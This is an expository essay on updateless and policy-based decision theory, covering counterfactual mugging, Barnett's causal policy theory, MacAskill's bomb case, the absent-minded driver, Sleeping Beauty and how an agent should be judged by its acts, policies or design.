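The agent uses what she has observed only at the last step. McAllister points out that an agent who remembers the best policy therefore never has to calculate another expected utility. Finding that policy can be hard, however. With two acts and ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible records of what she has seen and 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits. Dai described a brute-force search only for simplicity and expected a real system to use a cleverer method.

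The utility term contains the agent's whole policy, not just her act in world w, so the outcome in one world can depend on what she would have done in another. Dai's original framework is more general because it allows utilities over combinations of worlds. For example, an agent could care mainly that at least one of the candidate programs runs well. The weighted sum applies when her preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others.

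### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, a few months before Dai's post. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money.

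| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateful agent who has seen tails gives heads a credence of 0. Paying would then cost her $100 and gain her nothing, so she refuses. CDT and EDT agree on this, as Barnett notes, since both use credences updated on everything observed so far. An updateless agent pays because she ignores the coin's result when comparing her options, and paying has an expected value of $4,950 while refusing has an expected value of $0.

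Dai wrote the case as a short computer program (with heads and tails swapped) that runs once for each result of the coin. His agent still gives the result it did not observe a nonzero probability. It can leave a world out of the calculation when its output makes no difference there, but its output after tails does affect the heads world, because the predictor there consults a model of how the agent answers after tails.

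The predictor need not be very accurate for paying to be the better policy. Suppose he is right with probability r about payers and refusers alike. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 5,000r − 50 and that of refusing is 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r exceeds 0.505.

A resolute chooser would also pay if she had adopted the plan before the toss, but the updateless agent pays even if she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. In the discussion beneath Dai's post, one participant suggested imagining that the agent's creator had unlimited time to fill in a table with the best output for every input. The creator would write "pay" next to "tails", because she would not know how any coin will land.

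An updateless agent does not pay everyone who claims to have tossed a coin. Barnett, whose version has stakes of $5 and $1,000,000, considers a psychologist who keeps tossing until the coin lands tails and then asks for the $5. The agent can never collect the million in that game, so a policy of paying is worth −$5 and she refuses. Her answer depends on how she came to be asked, so her prior has to cover that as well as the coin.

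### When updating makes no difference

Most choices involve no predictor, and in those an updateless agent behaves just like one who conditionalizes. Two assumptions are enough to prove it. First, the probability of each world is the same whatever the agent's policy. Second, she makes one observation in each world, and her utility there depends only on the act she performs after making it. We can then group the worlds by observation:

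V(π) = Σ over observations o [ Σ over worlds w in which she observes o: P(w) × U(w, π(o)) ]

Each bracket contains only one act, π(o), the act assigned to that observation, so she can maximize the total by choosing the best act for each bracket separately. Each bracket equals P(o) times the expected utility of π(o) according to her credences conditional on o. If P(o) is positive, this factor does not change which act is best, so the acts that are best by the prior are exactly those that are best after conditionalizing.

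The umbrella example shows this in numbers. The middle columns give how much each act adds to a policy's ex ante value, and the last column gives the expected utilities after conditionalizing.

| Forecast | Carrying adds | Leaving adds | After conditionalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (probability 0.44) | 2.64 | 1.20 | carry 6, leave 2.73 |
| Dry (probability 0.56) | 3.36 | 4.80 | carry 6, leave 8.57 |

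Conditionalizing divides each row by the probability of the forecast. This scales the expected utilities of both acts by the same factor, so the better act stays better. Conditionalizing and choosing by the prior no longer agree when an observation has probability 0. What the agent does after such an observation adds nothing to any policy's expected utility, so every act is equally good by the prior. The usual formula for conditional credence would require dividing by 0.

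Dai gives an example in which an AI makes Bayesian predictions without updating. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The AI chooses the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. After one red ball is drawn, that function returns 4/9, the share of red balls left in the urn. A conditionalizing agent would make the same prediction, but this AI reaches it by comparing functions and never revises a credence.

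This also answers an objection in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that choosing by the prior would mean ordering avocado. Abram Demski replies in the comments that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever you turn out to like. If the prior gives avocado a 70% chance of being your favourite, and only your favourite is worth anything, ordering according to taste gets you a good sandwich every time, compared with 70% of the time if you always order avocado.

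Predictors, copies and forgetting can each break the agreement. In counterfactual mugging, the second assumption fails because the outcome after heads depends on the act assigned to tails:

V(π) = 0.5 × U(heads, π(tails)) + 0.5 × U(tails, π(tails))

An agent who conditionalizes on tails keeps only the second term. Problems arise when several copies of an agent act in the same world and the outcome depends on the combination of their acts. They also arise when an agent forgets, and so faces the same observation twice in one world without knowing which occasion it is. A single entry in her policy then governs both acts.

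The proof also relies on expected utility, which makes a policy's value a sum with a separate term for each observation. The agent in the Allais tree does not value lotteries that way, so her best plan can conflict with her later preference even though nobody predicts or copies her.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai's first version optimized only the output for the input it had received. He assumed this would produce the best overall policy, since the agent considers how its output is related to the outputs of its other instances. He then found a case in which optimizing this way does not produce the best policy.

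You have just been copied, and each copy has a number, 1 or 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if the two choose differently, and nothing otherwise. Suppose you are copy 1 and follow the first version of updateless decision theory. If your choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry your choosing B implies that it chooses B, and you expect nothing either way. If your choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then your choosing B implies that it chooses A. You then expect $10 either way and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither of you gets paid.

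The repair, known as UDT 1.1, sets the number aside and compares complete policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | B | B | $0 |
| Third | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth | B | A | $10 |

The third and fourth policies tie. Because both copies run the same program, they break the tie in the same way, say by taking the earlier policy on the list. Each then looks up its own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

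The first version can fail even when one policy is clearly best, so adding a rule for breaking ties is not enough to fix it. Suppose an agent sees how a coin has landed and then picks either $10 or $20. A predictor works out what she would have picked if it had landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two picks differ. If she expects that she would have picked $10 after the other result, then $10 is her best pick now. The same reasoning applies after the other result, so she can settle on $10 in both cases, with each pick the best response to the other. If she compares whole policies instead, she finds that picking $20 in both cases is worth twice as much.

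The repair works only if the copies are numbered. Without numbers, both copies have the same observation, so any policy that assigns a definite act makes them choose alike and earn nothing. The best they can do is toss separate coins, which gives them a 50% chance of choosing differently and an expected $5 each. Randomizing is therefore better than either definite act for unnumbered copies, although it could not help the walker with the umbrella.

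Joint optimization works smoothly only for agents that share a program and preferences. Agents with different preferences may rank the policies differently, in which case no single policy is best for all of them. Dai regarded this as a large unsolved problem and doubted that reasoning about how agents' choices are related could solve it.

### Working out what a policy brings about

To calculate U(w, π), the agent has to suppose that she has policy π, which she may not have, and work out what else would be different. CDT, EDT and functional decision theory differ over how to do this for single acts, and the same dispute arises for policies.

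Dai uses the logical consequences of S's output. If S returned a different output, every program that runs S would run differently. So would any program that runs a different but logically equivalent algorithm, which is why a good predictor's forecast changes with the agent's output. Dai leaves the details to what he calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for the solution to an unsolved problem.

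Barnett rejects the approach because of this problem. As in functional decision theory, the agent has to suppose something logically impossible, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The agent could therefore "prove" that the worse of two acts leads to a fabulous outcome, and choose it. Barnett proposes that the agent instead suppose she is a different kind of agent, with a different decision procedure, which is false but logically possible.

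His *policy-based causal decision theory* puts this idea into Pearl's causal diagrams. The diagram contains a node for the agent's policy, with arrows leading to her act and to any prediction based on her policy. CDT intervenes on the act. Barnett's theory intervenes on the policy and follows the effects forward:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "take a in this problem")) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, the policy causes both the act and the prediction, so setting it to one-boxing fills the closed box. In the smoking lesion problem, the policy has no effect on the lesion, so the agent smokes. Barnett rejects an evidential version, in which the agent conditions on having a policy instead of intervening on it. If people with the lesion tend to have the policy of smoking, that version favours not smoking, as a simple application of EDT does.

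In the causal version, the policy node must represent something physical. Barnett proposes that it represent the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI this would be its original source code, and for a person a collection of neurons. The initial state of the universe might also determine the policy, but it does not implement the policy, so the agent does not count as controlling that state.

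This choice can change which act is best. Suppose two agents that reason identically face a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent from it. The policy node is then the professor's writing, which causes both agents' acts, so cooperating is best. In the other version, the professor writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to produce the same algorithm independently. Each agent's policy then begins with its own student and has no causal influence on the other agent, so defecting is best.

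| Case | Evidential policy choice | Barnett's causal policy choice | Logical policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who models the agent | one box | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion, where the lesion is correlated with policy | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Twins built from one written algorithm | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Twins who share an algorithm by coincidence | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

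Defenders of the logical reading will find the last row odd, since the two agents are certain to act alike in both stories. A defender of the causal reading can reply, as two-boxers always have, that being certain two acts are correlated doesn't mean that one influences the other. Barnett accepts this principle but rejects two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

The answer can also depend on where the node is placed, which is disputed. In a case that Barnett takes from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, a researcher has copied the source code of a wealthy AI. The researcher can release a virus that costs each of them $150 unless the AI pays $100 to stop it, and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI can modify itself so that it never pays. A follower of CDT treats the probability of an attack as fixed at p. Modifying itself then has an expected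 cost of $150p, compared with $100p for staying as it is, so it doesn't modify itself. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a causal theory of policies would fail in the same way, because the copy already exists. Barnett answers that the policy node is the original code, from which the researcher's copy came, so setting that node to "never pay" prevents the attack.

For people, the boundary between an influence on a policy and a component of it is less clear. If a lesion shapes someone's decision procedure, it might seem to be part of the policy itself, and she would then have to treat it as something she controls. Barnett acknowledges that the boundary looks worryingly arbitrary.

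On Barnett's theory, an agent who chooses by policy need not pretend that she has always acted well. In another of his examples, a gym membership is worth $550 to an agent and costs $600, or $500 if she preregistered last year. She cannot remember whether she preregistered, and her credence that she did is p. The best complete plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If she joined merely because that plan was best, she would lose $50 if she had not preregistered. But the policies she compares differ only in what she does now. Joining is therefore worth 100p − 50, and she should join only if p is at least 0.5, exactly as under CDT.

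Choosing between policies does not make a decision theory updateless unless the theory also requires the agent to ignore her observations. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who intervenes on her policy refuses to pay if she holds the coin fixed at tails, but pays if she treats it as still random. Barnett explicitly adopts the rule that the agent should not condition on anything that happens between the policy node and the act. He admits that he has no compelling argument for paying in counterfactual mugging itself, and defends the rule by its results in Parfit's hitchhiker case.

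### The bomb

Ignoring observations is hardest to defend when they show that the act will kill you. In MacAskill's case, you know that you will burn to death if you take Left and lose only $100 if you take Right.

UDT's recommendation depends on what the predictor's simulation of you saw in the Left box. A commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out that he left this detail open.

| Policy | If the simulation saw an empty box | If the simulation saw a bomb |
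|---|---|---|
| Take Left only when it is empty | pay $100 once in a trillion trillion cases | pay $100 almost every time |
| Take Left even when you see a bomb | burn once in a trillion trillion cases | burn once in a trillion trillion cases |

If the simulation saw an empty box, UDT gives the common-sense answer, because a willingness to burn brings no benefit. In the version that *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* specifies, the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb. The policy of taking Left then saves $100 almost every time, so UDT recommends it. This recommendation depends on the predictor being extremely reliable. If you consider burning to death as bad as losing $10 million, taking Left is the better policy only if she errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

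MacAskill thinks the case shows that such theories violate a minimal constraint, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: when an agent is certain which state she is in and what each act will yield, she should choose the act that yields the most. Applying this constraint requires no theory of uncertainty. He answers the objection that a good Bayesian is never entirely certain of an empirical fact by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

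Demski replies that taking Left is optimal in a clear sense, since it belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior. He adds that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents would predictably come to face it, and should judge them by how they fare under that whole arrangement. MacAskill's description includes a predictor and her error rate, so it implies many cases in which there is no bomb. Agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb, whereas agents who would take Right see one nearly every time and pay $100.

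*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives a similar defence based on subjunctive dependence, since the forecast and the choice both depend on the agent's decision procedure. This explains why an agent whose procedure returns "Left" so rarely encounters a bomb. It is less helpful to an agent who already sees one, because if she takes Left, the forecast did not match her choice.

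Defenders also compare her to a gambler who accepted a bet at excellent odds and lost, which does not show that the bet was foolish. But a gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, while the person facing the bomb can still walk away for $100. She is like a gambler who has lost but not yet paid, and who could leave without anyone stopping her. The favourable odds she once had do not by themselves give this gambler a reason to honour the bet. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers such a reason by treating these choices as a form of cooperation with one's past self. That makes the recommendations more familiar, although few people would think they owe it to a past self to die to save $100.

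MacAskill and Demski agree about the calculations but rely on different premises. MacAskill needs the premise that whether an act is rational depends only on what it will lead to, given what the agent knows when she acts. This is close to Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability, and anyone who accepts it will also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski needs the premise that a policy's ex ante value is a reason to perform every act the policy assigns, even one the agent knows will only harm her. MacAskill can agree that the policy was best by the prior, so showing that it was does not establish Demski's premise.

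Barnett's appeal to the hitchhiker only partly supports the updateless premise. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she was disposed to pay, so she has already benefited from her policy. Neither the person who pays $100 after tails nor the person who takes Left and gets the bomb has benefited from hers. One could accept an intermediate rule that an agent should follow a policy to her own disadvantage only if she has already benefited from it. Under that rule she would pay the driver, refuse to pay the $100 and take Right, but before the coin toss she would have to admit that the rule costs her $4,950 in expectation.

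## Memory loss, copies and updating agents that choose the same policies

In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent pays because she ignores how the coin landed, while an agent who conditionalizes on tails refuses. But an agent does not always have to ignore evidence to follow the plan that is best ex ante. An agent who forgets, or who may be one of several copies, is unsure where she is as well as what the world is like. If she has suitable credences about her own position, she can update on everything she observes and still carry out that plan.

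### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver passes two identical exits and can never remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Because the exits look the same, his policy is a single probability p of driving on, with the ex ante value

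V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always leaving is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. The best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Randomizing helps the driver but not the walker with the umbrella, because one entry in the driver's policy governs two acts, so p appears squared. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives this as the reason absent-minded agents may need to randomize. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes absent-mindedness from forgetfulness. A forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, while an absent-minded agent cannot tell whether he has already decided and uses the same rule every time.

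Piccione and Rubinstein argued that such a driver would want to abandon his plan. Suppose he cannot randomize and plans to drive on at both exits. When he arrives at one, his credence that it is the first is 1/2, so leaving seems to be worth 2, twice the value of his plan. He now prefers to leave, although he has learned nothing and his preferences over outcomes have not changed. But if he infers that he would also have left at an earlier exit, he can conclude that he is at the first one and should drive on.

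The conflict disappears under the best policy, which is to drive on with probability 2/3. A driver who follows it reaches the first exit once per journey and the second an average of 2/3 times per journey. The first exit accounts for 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of his expected arrivals, so he assigns credence 3/5 to being there. He then compares exiting with driving on, assuming that he follows the policy at the other exit.

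| Where he is | Credence | Value of leaving | Value of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 3/5 | 0 | 2 |
| Second exit | 2/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 8/5 | 8/5 |

Driving on at the first exit is worth 2 because he will then leave at the second with probability 1/3 and drive past it with probability 2/3. Given his beliefs, the two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to deviate from his policy, but also no reason to prefer 2/3 to any other probability at this one exit.

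Both acts look better at the exit than the whole plan did at the start, when it was worth 4/3. The estimate rises because journeys that reach the second exit, the only ones worth more than 0, give him two occasions to make it. If he held his credence at 3/5 and asked which probability of continuing to use at both exits, he would choose 1/3. He would then give too much weight to the benefits of leaving at the second exit, because he would credit one decision with the effects of two. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry concluded in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting involve different considerations here but do not conflict.

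### Sleeping Beauty and self-locating credence

The driver's credence of 3/5 is *self-locating*, meaning that it concerns his own position in the world. The best-known puzzle about such credences is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, Beauty learns that someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will wake on Monday only. If it lands tails, she will wake on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

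*Thirders* answer 1/3. Heads contributes half an expected awakening and tails contributes one, so heads accounts for a third of the total. *Halfers* answer 1/2, because Beauty knew she would wake whichever way the coin landed. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares general versions of the two rules. Generalised Thirding makes credence in a position proportional to the expected number of visits to it, as the driver does. Generalised Double Halving keeps the prior probability of each complete history and divides it evenly among the agent's positions in that history. Under this rule, the driver's credence of being at the first exit would be 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

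In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) argues that both answers are partly right. He accepts that Beauty's evidence on Monday supports 1/3, but holds that the best update available to her, judged by the expected accuracy of her beliefs, yields 1/2. He similarly holds that someone who has lost evidence should keep her earlier belief.

Which answer is better for making decisions depends on the decision theory. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her the same bet on heads. She cannot tell her awakenings apart, so she will accept every time or never. The table compares the value of accepting when she plans on Sunday with its value under four ways of assessing the bet when she wakes.

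| Assessment | Win $15 on heads, lose $10 on tails | Win $30 on heads, lose $10 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday plan | −$2.50 | +$5.00 |
| CDT, credence 1/3 | −$1.67 | +$3.33 |
| CDT, credence 1/2 | +$2.50 | +$10.00 |
| EDT, credence 1/2 | −$2.50 | +$5.00 |
| EDT, credence 1/3 | −$8.33 | −$3.33 |

If the coin lands tails, she bets twice and loses $20 in total. A follower of CDT counts only the present bet, so she needs the thirder's higher credence in tails to give that loss its proper weight. A follower of EDT treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts on the other day, so she already counts both losses. If she also used the thirder's credence, she would count the second awakening twice.

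The mismatched pairings can lead to losses. On Sunday, a halfer who follows CDT would accept a bet that wins $18 on tails and loses $17 on heads. If she then accepts the $15 bet each time she wakes, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) lists research on which combinations of decision theory and self-locating belief avoid such Dutch books. The absent-minded driver has the same problem if he combines CDT with a credence of 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and driving on is worth 5/3, so he would abandon the best policy.

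### When the agent may be the prediction

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two choices are correlated only because of his poor memory. A predictor can create a similar correlation by running a copy of the agent. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the prediction in Newcomb's problem "you-complete". He thinks a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you.

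Neal's argument for taking one box against a nearly perfect predictor relies on the same idea. If your credence that you are the predictor's simulation is 1/2, CDT favours taking one box by $499,500. But if you wouldn't care about the real participant's money if you were the simulation, you would decide as though you were certainly real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure which of the two she is. He also doubts that anyone could simulate a human perfectly, but notes that a predictor could easily copy an artificial agent on a digital computer, along with its surroundings.

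Copies that follow the same policy can still act differently if the policy is randomized. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and bases the prediction on the majority. The best policy is to take one box with probability about 0.99983, which gains only eight cents on average over always taking one box. An updating participant who expects her copies to randomize in the same way has no reason to change this policy.

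*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the argument to less reliable predictors. A predictor could be right 75% of the time by tossing a coin, filling the closed box at random after heads, and simulating the agent after tails. The agent then has one position after heads and two after tails, as Beauty does. Its credence that it is the simulation is 1/3 if it is a thirder and 1/4 if it is a halfer, and CDT recommends taking only the closed box in either case.

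The two credences can lead to different choices when the clear box holds more money. If it holds $400,000, one-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing is worth $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT compares 1/3 × $1,000,000 with 2/3 × $400,000 and takes one box. A halfer compares 1/4 × $1,000,000 with 3/4 × $400,000 and takes both boxes.

The same reasoning can make an updating agent pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that after heads, the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing tails. An agent who sees tails then has credence 1/2 that she is the real agent after tails and 1/2 that she is the simulated agent after heads. By these updated credences, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as in the updateless calculation.

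### Predictors that run no simulation

Many predictors do not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe a general problem in which an agent chooses a policy π, which assigns a probability to each act. Other parts of the world, called *dependants*, have policies that vary with the agent's. A *dependence function* F maps each policy the agent might have to the resulting policy of each dependant. Cooper and colleagues evaluate the agent's policy ex ante by conditioning on it, as EDT would.

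Their *Generalised Generalised Thirding* gives the agent some credence in being a dependant even if it contains no copy of her. For each dependant, it uses a weight ρ and, for each act a, a substitute policy τ(a). These must satisfy, for small ε,

F((1 − ε)π + εa) ≈ F(π) + ερ(τ(a) − F(π))

If the agent moves slightly towards act a, the dependant moves towards τ(a) at ρ times that rate. The agent's credence that she is at a given position is proportional to the dependant's weight there times the expected number of visits to that position. If she is that dependant, she supposes that choosing a makes the dependant act according to τ(a).

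With the 75% predictor, if the agent takes one box with probability p, the closed box is full with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. If we give the prediction and the real agent a weight of 1 each, she has credence 1/2 in being each. If she is the prediction, choosing one box fills the closed box with probability 0.75, and choosing both fills it with probability 0.25. CDT then favours one box by 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500, without any coin or simulation.

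Cooper and colleagues prove that this works whenever the dependence function is differentiable, which rules out jumps and sharp corners. CDT accepts a policy if no act looks better than the policy to an agent who expects to follow it. With these credences, that happens exactly when no small shift in the policy towards an act would increase its ex ante value to first order. The policy with the highest ex ante value always meets this condition, so CDT accepts it.

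The credences are hard to interpret as beliefs about where the agent is. If we instead gave the 75% predictor a weight of 2 and made the substitute policies less sensitive to the agent's act, her credence in being the prediction would rise to 2/3, but CDT would accept the same policies. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many weights are possible.

The definition also doesn't specify how a dependant comes to depend on the agent. If people with the smoking lesion tend to have a policy of smoking, the lesion seems to qualify as a dependant. The agent would then have to give some credence to being a lesion, and CDT could recommend that she refrain from smoking. A causal decision theorist who wants to smoke needs a further principle to exclude the lesion.

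### Other policies that CDT accepts

A decision theory that accepts the best policy may accept others too, so accepting it is weaker than choosing it. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's utility is 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise done the opposite. That makes six simulations over the two decisions, so Dorothea's credence that she is in one of them is 6/7. CDT then accepts three policies.

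| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third policy is the best available and the second is the worst. CDT accepts the second because the two acts are equally good under it, as they are under the third. It also accepts constant defection because, if two simulations defect, the other cannot change the majority by cooperating. An updateless agent compares the values of all the policies and chooses the third.

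Under CDT, MacAskill's bomb also has more than one acceptable policy if the predictor simulates what you would do on seeing it. If you expect to take Left, you will almost never see a bomb outside the simulation. On seeing one, you should be nearly certain that you are simulated, so you take Left to keep the bomb out of the real box. If you expect to take Right, you will see a bomb both in the simulation and in reality. Taking Left then seems to carry a 50% chance of burning to death, so you take Right. But if you *know* that you are not simulated, CDT recommends Right whatever you expected to do, while an updateless agent still takes Left.

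CDT can also fail to recommend the best policy at all. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent who may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If she and the simulation can randomize independently, choosing a box at random is worth $0.50 on average. If their random choices always match, she would always pick the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, she thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so CDT tells her to pay for one.

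A second failure occurs when dependence functions jump. For example, a predictor might fill a box only if the agent's probability of taking it is exactly 1. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can make CDT accept the best policy in every such problem. They call a theory reasonable if it has the agent give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, think her act makes that copy more likely to do the same, and give no credence to positions that cannot occur.

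### What a policy leaves open about design

At least four machines could drive on with probability 2/3. The first chooses the probability of driving on, p, that maximizes 4p − 3p² before it sets out. The second combines CDT with Generalised Thirding and rechecks the policy at every exit. The third combines EDT with Generalised Double Halving, which leaves the probabilities of complete journeys unchanged and so gives the same best policy. The fourth rolls a die to follow a policy its builder has already calculated. A norm that requires the best policy permits all four. It excludes some combinations, such as CDT with a halfer's credences, but it doesn't exclude every design that uses CDT or every design that uses halving.

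An engineer may therefore have to choose between them on other grounds, such as how much computation they take. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* shows that, in problems with imperfect recall, it is NP-complete even to tell whether some policy reaches a given value or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin. No known method solves all large problems of this kind quickly. Policies that CDT accepts are better suited to optimization algorithms, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that every game with imperfect recall has at least one. An engineer who settles for such a policy has no guarantee that it is the best.

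A finished machine's behaviour may also be weak evidence about its design. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) discusses a driver who succeeds only by leaving at the second exit. If he cannot remember whether he has passed the first exit, his best policy is to toss a fair coin at each one, which succeeds a quarter of the time. With memory, he could leave at the second exit every time. An observer who sees a machine tossing coins at exits therefore cannot tell whether it is choosing well without knowing what it can remember.

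## By what standard a decision procedure is judged

MacAskill and Demski disagree about the bomb case partly because they disagree about what a decision theory should evaluate. A theory can evaluate single acts, whole policies or the agents that carry them out, and these evaluations can conflict.

### Acts, policies and agents

The computer scientist Cole Wyeth distinguishes three kinds of theory in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*:

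- An action theory evaluates acts. It assumes that the agent affects the world only through what it does, as most work in economics and reinforcement learning does. CDT belongs here.
- A policy theory evaluates policies when the environment can respond to the policy itself. Newcomb's predictor responds in this way, because it knows something about how the agent decides.
- An agent theory evaluates agents as physical things that someone might build. It has to allow for everything about them that affects the world, including their hardware.

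Newcomb's problem can have one answer for an agent choosing what to do and another for someone designing an agent. Wyeth would take both boxes if he knew that he was not in a simulation. But someone designing an agent for a universe full of Newcomb predictors should make it take one box. If the predictor reads neurons directly, the best design depends on which patterns of neurons it rewards, and a designer who has never encountered such a predictor can hardly know that. The best thing to build may not even be intelligent; in Wyeth's example, it might be a boat if a flood is coming.

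MacAskill uses a similar distinction to reconcile the theories. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a "global" version of CDT that assesses character as well as acts. On this version, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski attributes a similar view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations with him. CDT and EDT would then be standards for judging acts and updateless theory a standard for judging policies, so the theories would not contradict each other.

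Someone who has seen the coin land tails in counterfactual mugging still needs to know whether the best act or the best policy should determine what she does. Refusing to pay is the best act, but the best policy requires paying.

### Rational dispositions and the acts that follow

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and so begs him to kill them, and the robber sees that threats are useless. It was rational for the man to take the drug even though it made him act irrationally. Parfit concluded that a theory of rationality can tell people to become disposed to violate it without thereby being false.

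In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended the *constrained maximizer*, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when cheating them would benefit her more. If other people can recognize her disposition, she gets offers of cooperation that a cheat would miss. A partner who cooperates only with people he expects to cooperate rewards her disposition much as Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have such a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

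Parfit answered Gauthier by imagining two people on an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. She rationally makes herself disposed to ignore threats, and lets him see it. Then he forgets this and threatens her anyway. If she ignores him, they both die. Gauthier's principle implies that ignoring him is rational, which Parfit found impossible to believe. The case closely resembles MacAskill's bomb, since a disposition that was excellent to have in advance kills the agent on the rare occasion that something goes wrong.

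Gauthier later weakened his principle. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that an agent should carry out a plan only if she can expect to do better by carrying it out than she would have done if she had never adopted it. Like the rule that an agent should keep to a costly policy only if she has already benefited from it, the revised principle supports paying Parfit's driver but not paying $100 after tails. It also does not support ignoring the threat on the island.

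### Putting a procedure into a problem

Demski argues against MacAskill's reconciliation by distinguishing three stances towards decision theory. On the advice stance, a theory should give good advice to someone who faces a choice. On the design stance, it should tell us how to build procedures that choose well. On the naturalist stance, it should explain agency as we find it in the world, and we judge it by how much it helps us understand. These correspond roughly to Wyeth's levels of acts, policies and agents, but Wyeth wants a separate field for each level, while Demski treats the stances as perspectives on one subject.

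An adviser needs to know what a person believes, what they want and which acts are available to them. Demski calls this combination a *decision-point*. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns an act. Demski defines a decision problem as a function, possibly involving chance, that takes a whole procedure and returns a world and a utility. The world is a record of what happened when someone put the procedure into the situation. Most philosophers would say instead that a decision-point is itself a decision problem.

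Transparent Newcomb, with a predictor who is never wrong, looks like this:

1. Call the procedure on the decision-point of someone who sees a full box.
2. If it returns "one box", put $1,000,000 in the box. Otherwise leave the box empty.
3. Call the procedure again on what the agent actually sees, and pay her accordingly.

A procedure that returns "one box" at step 1 earns $1,000,000, and one that returns "both boxes" earns $1,000. The problem can call the procedure on any number of decision-points, but it cannot read the source code. This restriction excludes a predictor who pays people for believing in CDT, whatever they do. Defenders of functional decision theory often restrict their claims to "fair" problems for a similar reason, and a commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* counts Parfit's hitchhiker as a fair problem.

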